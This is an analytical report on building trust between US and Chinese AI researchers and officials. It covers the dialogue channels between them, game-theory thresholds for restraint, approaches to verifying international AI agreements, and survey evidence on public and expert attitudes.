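# Trust between Western and Chinese AI researchers and policymakers: obstacles, collaboration and closed borders

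## Who the two sides are and how they have met

Companies in the United States and China build most of the world's strongest artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Researchers and officials in both countries have said publicly that such systems could do great harm, by helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons or by escaping human control, and that these dangers cross borders. The two countries have still found it hard to act together. In the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials see a trap in any American proposal to limit a capability. In September 2026, President Donald Trump explained American reluctance by saying that a country that is ahead does not open its work to its rival (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

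Trust here means believing, firmly enough to take some risk, that the other side would rather cooperate than exploit one's cooperation. People on both sides have tried for years to build it through joint research, study abroad and private talks, while both governments have made it harder for them to meet.

### The parties

The West here means North America, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Researchers are people who build or study AI systems in universities, institutes and companies, and scholars who study what governments do with those systems. Policymakers are the officials and legislators who write and enforce the rules on AI, and their advisers. Many people belong to both groups over their careers. For example, a retired diplomat at a university may count as a scholar one year and an envoy the next.

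Western governments deal with China in different ways. Britain invited China to the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, and France invited it to a successor summit in Paris in 2025. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, the China analyst Sheehan reports that Chinese leaders thought the British invitation came at the last minute, while the French one came early and at leader level. China sent a vice-minister of science to Britain and a vice premier to Paris.

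The US government's responsibility for AI is spread across several agencies. The National Security Council, the State Department and the Commerce Department have all taken part in talks with China, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has taken the lead since 2026. The government's expertise in testing advanced models is mainly in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body within the Commerce Department. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others voluntarily let CAISI examine their models, but it cannot block a release. Britain has its own testing body, the AI Security Institute, and the European Commission's AI Office oversees the most capable models under the EU's AI Act.

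China divides the work differently. Sheehan describes these roles:

- The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, writes and enforces most of the binding rules on AI.
- The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, coordinates AI policy among the ministries, though Beijing has never made that role public.
- The Ministry of Science and Technology led the early AI plans and now advises the top leadership on scientific strategy.
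- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles industrial uses and much of the technical testing.
- The Ministry of Foreign Affairs conducts AI diplomacy, which its arms control department coordinates.
- The Ministry of State Security, the foreign intelligence service, takes part in testing for cyber vulnerabilities.

The Communist Party stands above all of them, and its commissions hold the real power. Sheehan finds that Americans looking for a counterpart repeatedly face the same difficulty, because the Chinese officials best placed to talk to foreigners often have little power, while the powerful ones often have little experience of foreigners or little wish to meet them. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes a similar problem in both capitals, where the people who understand advanced models best tend to lack authority and those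 with authority lack the means to evaluate a model. Even complete trust between two scientists may therefore not commit either government to anything.

Four Chinese research bodies appear repeatedly in the record of contact. The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing, a think tank that opened on 7 November 2018, is the usual host or partner for talks about AI and war. It describes its task as serving China's foreign policy and national security. Donations provide most of its funding, and according to its published leadership list, a deputy secretary of the university's Party committee heads its management committee. Western visitors are therefore meeting scholars who are fairly close to the state, though they are not officials.

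The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) opened a week after CISS. Peking University's *Professor Huang Tiejun becomes the first dean* (2018) reports that the science minister and the mayor of Beijing attended the ceremony. BAAI is a non-profit institute whose founding members include companies and universities, and it soon became a meeting place. Its 2019 conference drew 1,500 people, including leading experts from the United States, Britain and Canada, according to an account published by Ding (2019) in *ChinAI #73*. In March 2025 the US Commerce Department put BAAI on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American firms need a licence to supply with controlled goods. BAAI responded that it publishes its research and takes part in international talks on AI safety (Cheng, 2025, *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*). BAAI could be both a security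 concern for the United States and an open research partner, which is much of what makes trust difficult.

The Chinese Academy of Sciences is the state-run national academy, with research institutes across the sciences. Its Institute of Automation works on AI and belongs to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, calls China's self-described counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and the United States. According to Sheehan, Chinese experts heard from foreign colleagues in 2024, when the Biden administration was preparing a network of such institutes, that China would need its own even to be considered for an invitation. After months of argument over which part of the bureaucracy should own the new body, Beijing chose an association of existing organisations. Sheehan doubts that it has much power beyond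 what its members already had.

The companies matter because they have the most advanced models. The main Chinese companies are DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Moonshot AI, Zhipu and Huawei, which also makes AI chips.

### The channels of contact

Western and Chinese AI researchers and policymakers exchange three kinds of knowledge. Published results are open to anyone with an internet connection and require no meeting. Unwritten know-how, such as why certain training runs failed or how to keep thousands of chips working together, passes mostly between people who work side by side. The third kind is knowledge of people and their aims, such as who means what they say, who can influence a minister, and what the other side fears. Trust depends mostly on this third kind, while the security case against contact is largely about know-how. People who spend a year in a shared laboratory gain both, so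 a rule that stops one will usually stop some of the other.

| Channel | Who meets | What mainly passes |
|---|---|---|
| Study abroad | Students and supervisors, for years | Know-how and close knowledge of persons |
| Joint papers | Researchers at institutions in both countries | Results, and some of the know-how behind them |
| Conferences | Researchers, for a few days | Results, and first acquaintance |
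| Company laboratories | Engineers with one employer | Know-how |
| Track 2 | Non-officials only, often former officials | Knowledge of persons, and of aims at second hand |
| Track 1.5 | Officials in a private capacity, with outside experts | Knowledge of aims, closer to official thinking |
| Track 1 | Governments | Official positions and commitments |

Joint papers are the broadest of these channels. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, note that American and Chinese researchers collaborate with each other more than researchers from any other two countries. Governments have cooperated on AI much less than universities or companies.

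The best-known company laboratory is Microsoft Research Asia, which Bill Gates set up in 1998. Its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. In 2015 a team there under Kaiming He introduced deep residual networks, a design in which blocks of layers add their output to their input, which made it possible to train far deeper networks. AI developers around the world adopted the published design, and staff who left the laboratory took their experience to their next jobs.

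Diplomats number the remaining channels by how official they are. Track 1 is talks between governments. Track 1.5 brings together outside experts and officials attending in a private capacity. Track 2 includes no serving officials, and IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs* defines it as informal and unofficial contact between private citizens or groups. These private citizens can still be close to government. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) described the American and Chinese experts who met there in May 2024 as influential people with close government ties, which are part of the reason to hold such a meeting.

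The longest-running Track 2 series on AI and security is between CISS and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Two private foundations, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, have funded it, and the two teams have met in neutral countries, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. Nearly 40 people took part in the twelfth round, in Munich in February 2025, where Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and Cecilia Rouse, the president of Brookings, gave speeches. The series had reached fourteen rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

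A parallel series of dialogues covers the digital economy. At its eighth round, in Beijing in October 2025, former officials and experts from universities, think tanks and industry talked off the record for four days and produced a written text, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). Beijing Review (2023) reported that the organisers pass these texts to government agencies on both sides. Track 2 talks are usually meant to reach people who can act on them this way, though officials may not read the texts.

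Track 1 delegations are larger and their conversations stiffer. At the first government meeting devoted to AI, in Geneva in 2024, China's foreign ministry led a delegation that included four other agencies and a Party commission. The United States sent the National Security Council, the State Department and, as far as Sheehan knows, only one other agency, the Commerce Department. In the summer of 2026, the United Nations convened all 193 member states in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance (Brookings 2026). That July, 29 countries including China and Russia founded a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, but no major Western economy joined, according to Lingua Sinica's *China and 28 Nations Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*.

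### Chronology, 2017 to 2026

- 2017: China's State Council, its cabinet, issued the New Generation AI Development Plan, and the science ministry took the lead in carrying it out, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes.
- November 2018: The US Justice Department opened the China Initiative, a programme of investigations that reached many scientists with ties to China.
- October 2019: Brookings and CISS began their Track 2 dialogue.
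- March 2020: China closed its borders to nearly all foreigners because of Covid-19, and it ended quarantine for arrivals only in January 2023.
- November 2023: China, the United States, Britain and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI.
- November 2023: Biden and President Xi Jinping discussed AI at their summit in Woodside, California.
- May 2024: American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for the first government dialogue on AI.
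- November 2024: Biden and Xi agreed in Peru that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- February 2025: China launched CnAISDA at the time of the Paris summit.
- May 2026: Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, China's foreign ministry said in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).
- September 2026: Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to set up an incident channel, a line of communication for serious AI incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).
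- November 2026: Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, by Bessent's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

### Three questions for the evidence

People who argue for or against contact often treat three separate questions as one.

The amount of contact can be measured by counting papers with authors in both countries, students enrolled, visas granted and rounds of talks held. Brookings and CISS held fourteen rounds of talks, and kept meeting while relations between their governments got worse. The number of rounds doesn't measure what anyone learned.

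Judging whether contact corrects false beliefs requires knowing what people believed before and after they met, and what is true. Contact might correct a misperception, which is a belief about the other side that the available record shows to be wrong. But not every negative belief is a misperception. A Chinese official may think that American export controls on advanced chips aim to keep China behind in AI. Bucknall and colleagues describe the controls as explicitly designed to protect an American advantage, so friendly contact should not change that official's mind. Contact can also correct a belief by lowering trust, when someone who had trusted too easily learns more.

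Xiao Qian, a deputy director of CISS, writes that in her own observation many experts on both sides share similar concerns about where AI is heading. Even if she is right, corrected beliefs may not change what governments do. Ministers may never hear of the experts' shared concerns, or may hear of them and decide on other grounds, such as an election or a trade dispute. To show that corrected beliefs made a difference, one has to follow a particular idea from a meeting into a decision and rule out that the government would have decided the same way regardless.

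The kinds of evidence differ in what they can show. Theoretical work derives what would follow if states reasoned in a certain way, so its conclusions depend on whether they do. Surveys record what people are willing to tell a stranger, and people in China may hold back some of what they think. Experiments can isolate a cause, though the participants are usually students or members of the public rather than officials. Comparing documents can expose a mistaken belief about the other side's stated policy, but officials do not always follow the policy they publish. Publication and career records cover huge numbers of people, but those who choose to work with foreigners probably trusted them more to begin with. Natural experiments avoid that problem by using an outside event, such as a new flight route or a sudden investigation, that changed how much people met for reasons unrelated to how they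 felt about each other. Collections of rules show what the law permits, though a nervous university may permit less. Case reports of talks are the closest evidence to the people who make decisions, but very often the organisers write them, and they have spent years on the talks and want them to have mattered.

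## What theory says about building trust between rivals

The political scientist Andrew Kydd also defines trust as the belief that a rival would rather cooperate than exploit one's cooperation, in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), as quoted in E-IR's *Does Cooperation at the International Level Require Trust?* This belief comes in degrees. One American official may think there is a 30% chance that Beijing would prefer a shared limit on dangerous models to a secret lead, while a colleague puts the chance at 70%.

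Reliance differs from trust because it is something people do, whatever they believe. A Chinese company that trains its models on American chips relies on the supplier, perhaps only because it has no better option. Robbins (2016) makes a similar distinction, defining trust as a belief about a particular person on a particular matter and excluding risk-taking.

Trusting a rival is different from having confidence in a verification system, which is a belief about instruments and inspectors. An officer can count a rival's missiles on satellite photographs without having any opinion of the rival's aims. *The evolution of trust as a cognitive shortcut in repeated interactions* (2025), a game-theory paper that builds on the work of the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, treats trust as a reduction in monitoring. By that measure, two players who check each other's every move can cooperate for years without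 trust. Trust is also different from liking, since two scientists may enjoy working together while each suspects the other's government.

Some practitioners think trust is irrelevant. E-IR reports that Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, rejects it and would have each side attend to the other's interests. He and Kydd disagree less than it seems, because the uncertainty Kydd describes is about those interests, namely whether the rival gains more from keeping a bargain or from breaking it.

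### How much trust cooperation needs

John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" in 1950. As the Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the 'Security Dilemma'?* explains, a state that arms or forms alliances to make itself safer tends to make others less safe. They often respond in kind, which leaves nobody better off. In AI, a government that buys more chips and rushes its laboratories out of fear looks to other countries much like one that wants to dominate.

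Game theorists describe the choice facing a fearful but well-meaning state as an assurance game, or stag hunt. Each side either restrains itself or races. The numbers below are illustrative payoffs to one side, and higher is better.

| | The other side restrains itself | The other side races |
|---|---|---|
| This side restrains itself | R = 4 | S = 0 |
| This side races | T = 3 | P = 2 |

A trustworthy state prefers mutual restraint (R) to a lead gained by exploiting the other side (T). An untrustworthy state prefers the lead, and it does better by racing whether the other side races or holds back, which puts it in a prisoner's dilemma.

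Suppose that a trustworthy state believes with probability p that its rival is trustworthy too, and that trustworthy rivals restrain themselves while untrustworthy ones race. Restraint then brings it pR + (1−p)S on average, and racing brings pT + (1−p)P. Restraint is the better choice when

p > (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

P − S is what the state loses by trusting a rival that races. R − T is what it gives up by racing against a rival that would have shown restraint. With the payoffs in the table, the threshold is 2/3, or 67%. If the state comes to fear that its rival would use a breakthrough in AI to gain a decisive and lasting lead, and S falls from 0 to −4 as a result, the threshold rises to 6/7, or 86%. An official who was 75% sure that the rival would show restraint would have chosen restraint before and would now choose to race, even though the rival's behavior has not changed.

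Fear of the race itself, by contrast, lowers the threshold. If both sides expect an unrestrained race to end almost as badly as losing it (P = −3, S = −4), the threshold drops to 50%. Two advisers with the same opinion of Beijing can therefore disagree about restraint because one mainly fears losing and the other an accident.

The formula also assumes that a trustworthy rival will cooperate, but that rival has doubts of its own. If Washington thinks there is an 80% chance that Beijing is trustworthy, and an 80% chance that a trustworthy Beijing would trust Washington enough to hold back, it should put the chance of restraint at only 64%. That is below the required 67%, so two states may still race even if both want restraint and are fairly sure of each other.

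This shows that such a tragedy is possible, but not that it is common. Kydd argues that seeing states in conflict should make observers more convinced that those states are untrustworthy, and that most mistrust in the Cold War was justified because the Soviet Union was not trustworthy. Finding out whether American and Chinese mistrust is mostly misunderstanding requires evidence from documents, not a model.

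### How beliefs change

Bayes' rule gives how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. An official might start out thinking there is a 50% chance that a counterpart in the other country is trustworthy, then learn that a laboratory there has warned foreign colleagues about a dangerous flaw in its own model. If 90% of trustworthy counterparts and 40% of untrustworthy ones would allow such a warning, then out of 100 counterparts, half of them trustworthy, 45 trustworthy and 20 untrustworthy ones would allow it. The official should therefore raise the probability that the counterpart is trustworthy to 45/65, or 69%.

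That just passes the 67% threshold but is well short of the 86% needed where people fear a decisive lead. A second, independent observation of the same strength would raise the belief to 84%, and a third to 92%.

Trustworthy and hostile counterparts would both say that AI should benefit all humanity, because neither gives anything up by saying it. Someone who put the chance that the counterpart is trustworthy at 50% therefore has no reason to change that estimate, however sincere the speaker. Game theorists call such statements cheap talk. The 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi that humans must control the use of nuclear weapons is close to cheap talk as evidence about aims, because a hostile state also wants to keep machines from controlling its weapons. But *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance* shows that leaders can reveal their true preferences just by announcing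 that they will cooperate, if competing firms make expensive changes because they expect that cooperation. On AI, this would require companies to risk money on a diplomatic announcement.

A costly signal is an act that a side with hostile aims would lose too much by copying. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, finds that such signals can reassure if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. The usual example is cutting forces that are useful mainly for attack, because an expansionist state that did this would give up the conquests it wants. In AI, a government might hold back a model that would have given its armed forces an advantage. But its rival has to be able to see this, and observers abroad cannot tell a model kept inside a laboratory from one that was never built.

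Kydd proposes that rivals who deeply mistrust each other start with a smaller issue. In the version described in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020), two sides first decide whether to cooperate on the smaller issue, and each sees what the other did before they decide on the main one. The first issue must be small enough that a trustworthy side will risk cooperating, but large enough that an untrustworthy side would rather cheat immediately than cooperate now and cheat later.

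The same payoffs can be used to calculate how large that first step should be. Here an untrustworthy side values exploitation at 4 and mutual restraint at 3, and its other payoffs are unchanged. The last column gives the first step's stakes, as a share of the main issue's, at which trustworthy sides cooperate and untrustworthy ones do not.

| Starting belief that the other side is trustworthy | Payoff when the other side exploits one's restraint | First step that tells the two apart |
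|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 67% to 200% |
| 20% | 0 | 22% to 29% |
| 50% | −4 | 29% to 40% |
| 20% | −4 | 8.0% to 8.7% |

More mistrust and more fear both make the first step smaller and harder to get right. No government can measure its stakes to within one percentage point. The range of workable steps can also disappear. If a secret lead in AI were worth 10 to an untrustworthy side instead of 4, then in the last two rows that side would willingly fake any step that a trustworthy side would dare to take. Offensive realists, who hold that states must assume the worst about each other, argue more generally that the conditions for a credible signal rarely if ever occur.

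Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model on 321 people at Purdue University, almost all of them undergraduates. A computer paired the players at random and made each one benign or hostile. Players knew their own type but only the probability that their partner was benign, which was 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3. In the final round, a benign player earned $1 if both cooperated, 67 cents for exploiting the partner, 33 cents if both defected and nothing if the partner exploited them. By the formula above, these payoffs put the threshold at 50%. The stakes in the first round ranged from a fifth of those in the final round to twice as much.

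As Kydd predicted, a cooperative first move was better evidence that a player was benign when the stakes were higher. Benign players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves when the first round was worth least, and nearly 85% when it was worth most. Benign pairs ended up cooperating most often when the first-round stakes were in the middle of the range. But Kydd had also written that trustworthy states can reassure each other "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". When the odds of a benign partner were only 1/3, 60–80% of benign pairs failed to cooperate in the end, even at middling stakes. Students playing for a dollar may behave differently from ministers, but Yoder and Haynes had set conditions that favoured cooperation, and real rivals would also have old grievances and advisers who benefit from suspicion.

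### What is lost when nobody meets

Closed borders cut off much of the evidence about whether a counterpart can be trusted. Speeches and published policies still get through, but trustworthy and untrustworthy counterparts would mostly produce the same ones. A visitor can ask an unexpected question and see who answers it, or find out whether a promise from last year's meeting was kept. Without such evidence, an official has no reason to change an earlier belief about the other side, so a mistaken belief goes uncorrected.

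Silence can also mislead. In the example above, 10% of trustworthy counterparts and 60% of untrustworthy ones would have given no warning about the flaw, so an official who expected a warning and heard nothing should lower their estimate that the counterpart is trustworthy from 50% to 14%. But if an exit rule or a refused visa kept the scientist at home, the silence is not evidence of what the scientist wanted. An official who doesn't know about the rule or the refusal may mistake the silence for hostility.

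People also interpret evidence in light of what they already believe. The political scientist Janice Gross Stein says in *Roundtable XI-4* (Jervis, Stein and colleagues, 2019) that people who have classed a leader as an enemy are overwhelmingly likely to explain away a peaceful signal. Suppose an official wrongly thinks 80% of untrustworthy laboratories would give the warning as a trick. The same event then raises the official's belief that the laboratory is trustworthy from 50% to only 53%. More meetings won't increase this official's trust much unless they also change the assumption about tricks.

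### Whether trust has to come first

Xiao Qian (2026) describes a cultural difference in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, an article for the website China-US Focus. She writes that Western security governance often treats trust as something that rules, mechanisms and transparency can gradually build, while Chinese diplomacy more commonly treats it as a precondition for cooperation. From the Chinese point of view, setting up formal cooperation on sensitive technology amid deep distrust often seems to carry more risk than benefit.

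If she is right, the two sides could wait for each other indefinitely. An American delegation would propose exchanging test results to build trust, and a Chinese delegation would want some proof of good faith before exchanging anything.

Her other writing makes the contrast look weaker. In *Can U.S. and China Rebuild Trust on AI?*, Xiao (2025) proposes that both governments mark out the areas where cooperation is impossible, start exchanges in less sensitive ones "and then gradually build trust". In *Beyond the AI Race*, she again recommends building trust in small steps and cites Cold War hotlines and arms control agreements as precedents. She also suggests joint or parallel exercises in which an AI failure looks like a deliberate attack. She calls these methods Western in her 2026 article, but even there she recommends limited cooperation without strategic trust, to make miscalculation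 less likely.

She also gives no example of a negotiation in which the cultural difference decided the result, and American officials make trust a precondition too. Trump's remark that a country that is ahead does not open its work to its rival does not fit a strategy of building trust through transparency. Kydd's model is compatible with both views, because every step requires some trust and a step that goes well creates more.

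The remaining contrast is a dispute about who should move first, and with what. At the Geneva talks in 2024, Xiao writes, the Chinese side took a stern position on American trade restrictions, while the American side focused on safety risks and what it regarded as China's misuse of AI. In Kydd's terms, Beijing was asking for a costly signal. A government that wanted to hold China back would give up a great deal by lifting its export controls, so lifting them would be real evidence of its aims. It would also be a very large first step for a government that fears exploitation, and the table above suggests why Washington would refuse even if its intentions were good.

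### Trust between leaders

Nicholas Wheeler, a scholar of international relations, thinks Kydd's kind of calculation misses what happens when leaders meet. In *Trusting Enemies* (2018), he argues that two leaders can form a bond in which each comes to value the other's security and, at the extreme, stops calculating the risk of betrayal. For this to happen, each must be able to see that the other may be acting out of fear, and that their own actions may be causing it. They must also meet in person, because people judge sincerity partly from expression and manner. Wheeler's strongest example is Mikhail Gorbachev's relationship with Presidents Ronald Reagan and George H. W. Bush at the end of the Cold War, though he acknowledges that Bush never stopped weighing the risks.

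Robert Jervis points out in the same roundtable that only one of Wheeler's three cases produced both a bond and an agreement. In another, the prime ministers of India and Pakistan, Atal Bihari Vajpayee and Nawaz Sharif, came to trust each other in 1999, but Pakistan's army chief wrecked their peace process by attacking India at Kargil. In the third, Barack Obama and Iran's supreme leader never met. Stein adds a case of peace made without such a bond. Anwar Sadat of Egypt and Menachem Begin of Israel disliked each other intensely, but their countries' peace has lasted for decades. Wheeler replies that Begin did not read Sadat's visit to Jerusalem as proof of peaceful intent, and that the peace needed American mediation.

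Personal trust between leaders is hard to rely on because leaders leave office. Kim Jong Un may have stalled on giving up North Korea's nuclear weapons because he expected Trump to be gone by 2021, according to Global Policy's *Book Review* of *Trusting Enemies*. Trump's current term ends in January 2029, and his successor will inherit any written agreements with Xi but not the two leaders' rapport. A leader may also pretend to bond so that the other lowers his guard, as Wheeler himself points out.

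The same limits apply to researchers and officials. One is what Wheeler calls capacity. People can be sincere and still be unable to keep their promises, as is often true of the Chinese officials whom foreigners meet. Personal trust is still useful if a visitor goes home with a more accurate account of the other side's fears and a minister acts on it.

### How far verification can replace trust

Verification can make cooperation possible for governments that do not trust each other. Suppose again that S is −4, so restraint requires 86% trust. If inspectors were certain to catch a violation early, the cheated side might fall only slightly behind, with a payoff of 1 instead of −4. The threshold would then drop to 50%. If inspectors had an 80% chance of catching the violation early, the cheated side's expected payoff would be 0 and the threshold would be 67%.

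Inspection can also deter cheating. Suppose an untrustworthy state gets a payoff of 3 from mutual restraint, 4 from cheating undetected, and 2 if inspectors catch it and the race resumes. It will comply if the chance of detection is above 50%, and the other side then hardly needs to trust it. But inspection has to be more reliable when cheating offers a larger gain. If undetected cheating would bring a decisive lead worth 10, the chance of detection must be above 87.5% to deter it.

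AI is harder to inspect than missiles, which need launchers, silos or submarines that satellites can photograph. A trained model is a set of files that someone can copy and carry away. Training an advanced model is easier to detect, because it takes large data centres with many chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore concentrates on projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Inspectors would have to check that owners had accurately described their declared computing work, and that nobody had a hidden data centre or a large, scattered collection of chips.

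They describe six largely independent ways of doing this:

- security features inside the chips, which log what the chips do;
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure physical signs such as power use;
- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- ordinary espionage.

Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the chip features and external devices until researchers improve them substantially. The methods that depend on people need little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work, since a government may need only a few loyal accomplices. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more hopeful about the near term. They argue that physical inspections of data centres can often substitute for technology that does not yet exist.

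Inspections of that kind also require a good deal of trust. Inspectors in a data centre might steal the models, and a government may suspect that a foreign supplier has built a back door into the chips or the sensors. Engineers from both sides would have to meet and examine the equipment together. A state that admits inspectors despite these risks also sends a costly signal, provided it hasn't moved the forbidden work elsewhere.

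Some governments cooperate without much trust by keeping a way out. Stiles finds in *Trust and Hedging in International Relations* that most of Europe's microstates hedge this way, accepting only arrangements with safeguards such as opt-out clauses. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to set up also requires little trust, because either side can ignore a message it doubts. A limit on training advanced models would require much more, because by the time a government discovered a violation and withdrew, its rival might already have the finished model.

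## What surveys and experiments show about trust and contact

Researchers have surveyed the public in the United States and China, scientists who publish on AI, and former American officials, because ministers and their advisers seldom answer questionnaires about how much they trust a rival. Other researchers have run experiments on whether meeting people from another group changes what someone thinks of that group.

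### The general public

*Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (Li, 2025) reports parallel surveys in the United States and China on whom people trust to govern AI. The options included both countries, the European Union, technology firms and research institutes. Respondents in each country trusted their own government most and the rival country least.

Li had expected this. In *Public Trust Toward Global AI Governance in Geopolitical Rivals* (2025), a talk summary, he argued that people trust their own country more than others, and that the gap is wider when they see the other country as hostile. If so, Americans' low trust in China on AI comes largely from the broader rivalry, and stricter Chinese AI rules might do little to raise it.

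The order in which respondents ranked the candidates doesn't show how much they trust any of them. Li asked who should lead global efforts on AI, and people probably tend to favour their own side when answering that question. Only 31% of Americans trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share for any country in Stanford University's AI Index Report 2026, according to dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology site. An American may therefore rank Washington first without trusting any candidate very much. Chinese respondents may have answered cautiously, but Americans produced the same order without facing the risks that would explain such caution, so it is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

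Li also found that people who think AI benefits society, and people who support international cooperation, trust a wide range of actors more, including the rival. He suggests that messages about shared benefits may help narrow the gap, but his surveys don't test that. Someone who already trusts Beijing has more reason to support cooperation with it, so the trust could come first. Some of these respondents may also be more trusting in general, since they rate almost everyone higher.

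Testing whether contact builds trust requires an experiment that gives a randomly chosen group of respondents a different message from the rest. The China Data Lab at the University of California San Diego ran a similar study in the United States and China at the same time. To imitate personal contact, it led some respondents to picture the other country's people and others to think of the country in the abstract. Both Americans and Chinese took a more favourable view when they pictured people. This is encouraging for exchange programmes, but an agreement on AI would depend on the other government keeping it, and someone can think well of a country's people while distrusting its leaders.

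Neither the United States nor China is widely trusted elsewhere to regulate AI. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covers 25 countries. In the median country, according to dev.ua, 53% trusted the EU to regulate AI, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. The EU might therefore be a more acceptable host or referee than either rival, though Li's American and Chinese respondents both trusted it less than their own governments.

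### Support for shared rules

Someone might distrust a rival and still want both sides to follow the same rules. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) tested this in December 2025 with a conjoint experiment on 14,239 adults in Brazil, Britain, China, Germany, India, South Africa and the United States. Respondents chose between pairs of invented proposals whose features varied at random, which let the researchers estimate how much each feature mattered. Each proposal favoured either innovation or safety, put either governments or companies in charge, and worked either nationally or internationally.

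Across the seven countries, people chose proposals that favoured safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals that favoured innovation. The other two features mattered about a quarter as much. The preference for safety was weaker in China, where it fell just short of statistical significance.

British and German respondents preferred international rules to national ones, Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg compare this with research on trade and the environment, where people's views tend to follow their country's competitive position. If the same is true of AI, Chinese and American reluctance to favor international rules would be partly self-interested, since the two leading countries have the most to lose by sharing control, and better information about the other side wouldn't remove it.

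Support for international rules was strongest for AI in warfare, the area where American and Chinese presidents have also reached their clearest agreements on AI.

Public opinion in the two countries is less hostile than Li's ranking might suggest. The Carter Center's *Threat and Opportunity* describes a survey of 2,506 people in China between October 2025 and January 2026. Respondents viewed the United States negatively and saw it as a threat to China's security, but thought China could potentially cooperate with it. In a US survey by the Committee of 100, an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans, only 23% of citizens supported banning Chinese researchers from American institutions. The share was 16% among Democrats and 34% among Republicans. China Daily, the Chinese state newspaper that reported the survey, has an obvious interest in such a result, though the figures are the committee's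 own.

### Former officials, experts and future elites

Voters and newspaper readers may not share the views of the people who negotiate agreements. Lundgren and Tallberg compared an elite group, defined as highly educated, high-income people in managerial or professional jobs, with everyone else. The elite cared less about putting safety first and more about keeping governments in charge, but the two groups did not differ significantly on national or international rules. This definition of elite would include a well-paid dentist, so the comparison is weak evidence about people who advise a president.

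In December 2025, the Center for Strategic and International Studies surveyed 79 former US officials and leading China experts for *Surveying the Experts*. None thought that China sees the United States as a close partner. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) asked 350 foreign policy experts what AI governance would look like by 2035, and more than 80% expected it to be fragmented. Many of these experts seem to want a binding agreement, though they do not expect one. They considered a deal between the United States and China the most likely route to it, which CFR calls a dim prospect given relations between the two countries.

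The nearest Chinese equivalent is a survey of students who may one day hold such positions. In April 2024, two researchers affiliated with Peking University surveyed 518 students there and 510 at Tsinghua, the country's two top universities. *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* reports that the students tended to think AI will not develop safely unless China and the United States cooperate. About 26% of them thought it would develop safely whatever the two countries did, according to the Jamestown Foundation's article of the same title.

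The students also ranked AI last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. If future Chinese officials don't fear the race itself, they will want more proof of American good faith before they accept limits. But the survey is more than two years old, and models have improved so much since then that students today might answer differently.

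### AI researchers

Researchers have more chances than most people to meet colleagues from the other country. The most detailed survey of whom they trust is by Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. In September and October 2019 they wrote to 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 524 answered at least some of the questions. Each respondent saw five organisations, drawn at random from a longer list, and rated how much they would trust each one to shape advanced AI in the public's best interests, from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal of trust).

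The table gives the average ratings, for all respondents and by where they took their first degree.

| Organisation | All | United States | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-governmental scientific organisations | 2.12 | 1.92 | 2.21 | 2.23 |
| Intergovernmental research bodies, such as CERN | 2.08 | 2.13 | 2.09 | 2.22 |
| European Union | 1.98 | 1.64 | 2.06 | 1.96 |
| United Nations | 1.74 | 1.73 | 1.85 | 1.81 |
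| Google | 1.35 | 1.41 | 1.71 | 1.12 |
| US government | 0.94 | 1.08 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Tencent | 0.69 | 0.54 | 1.59 | 0.54 |
| Chinese government | 0.38 | 0.14 | 1.30 | 0.25 |

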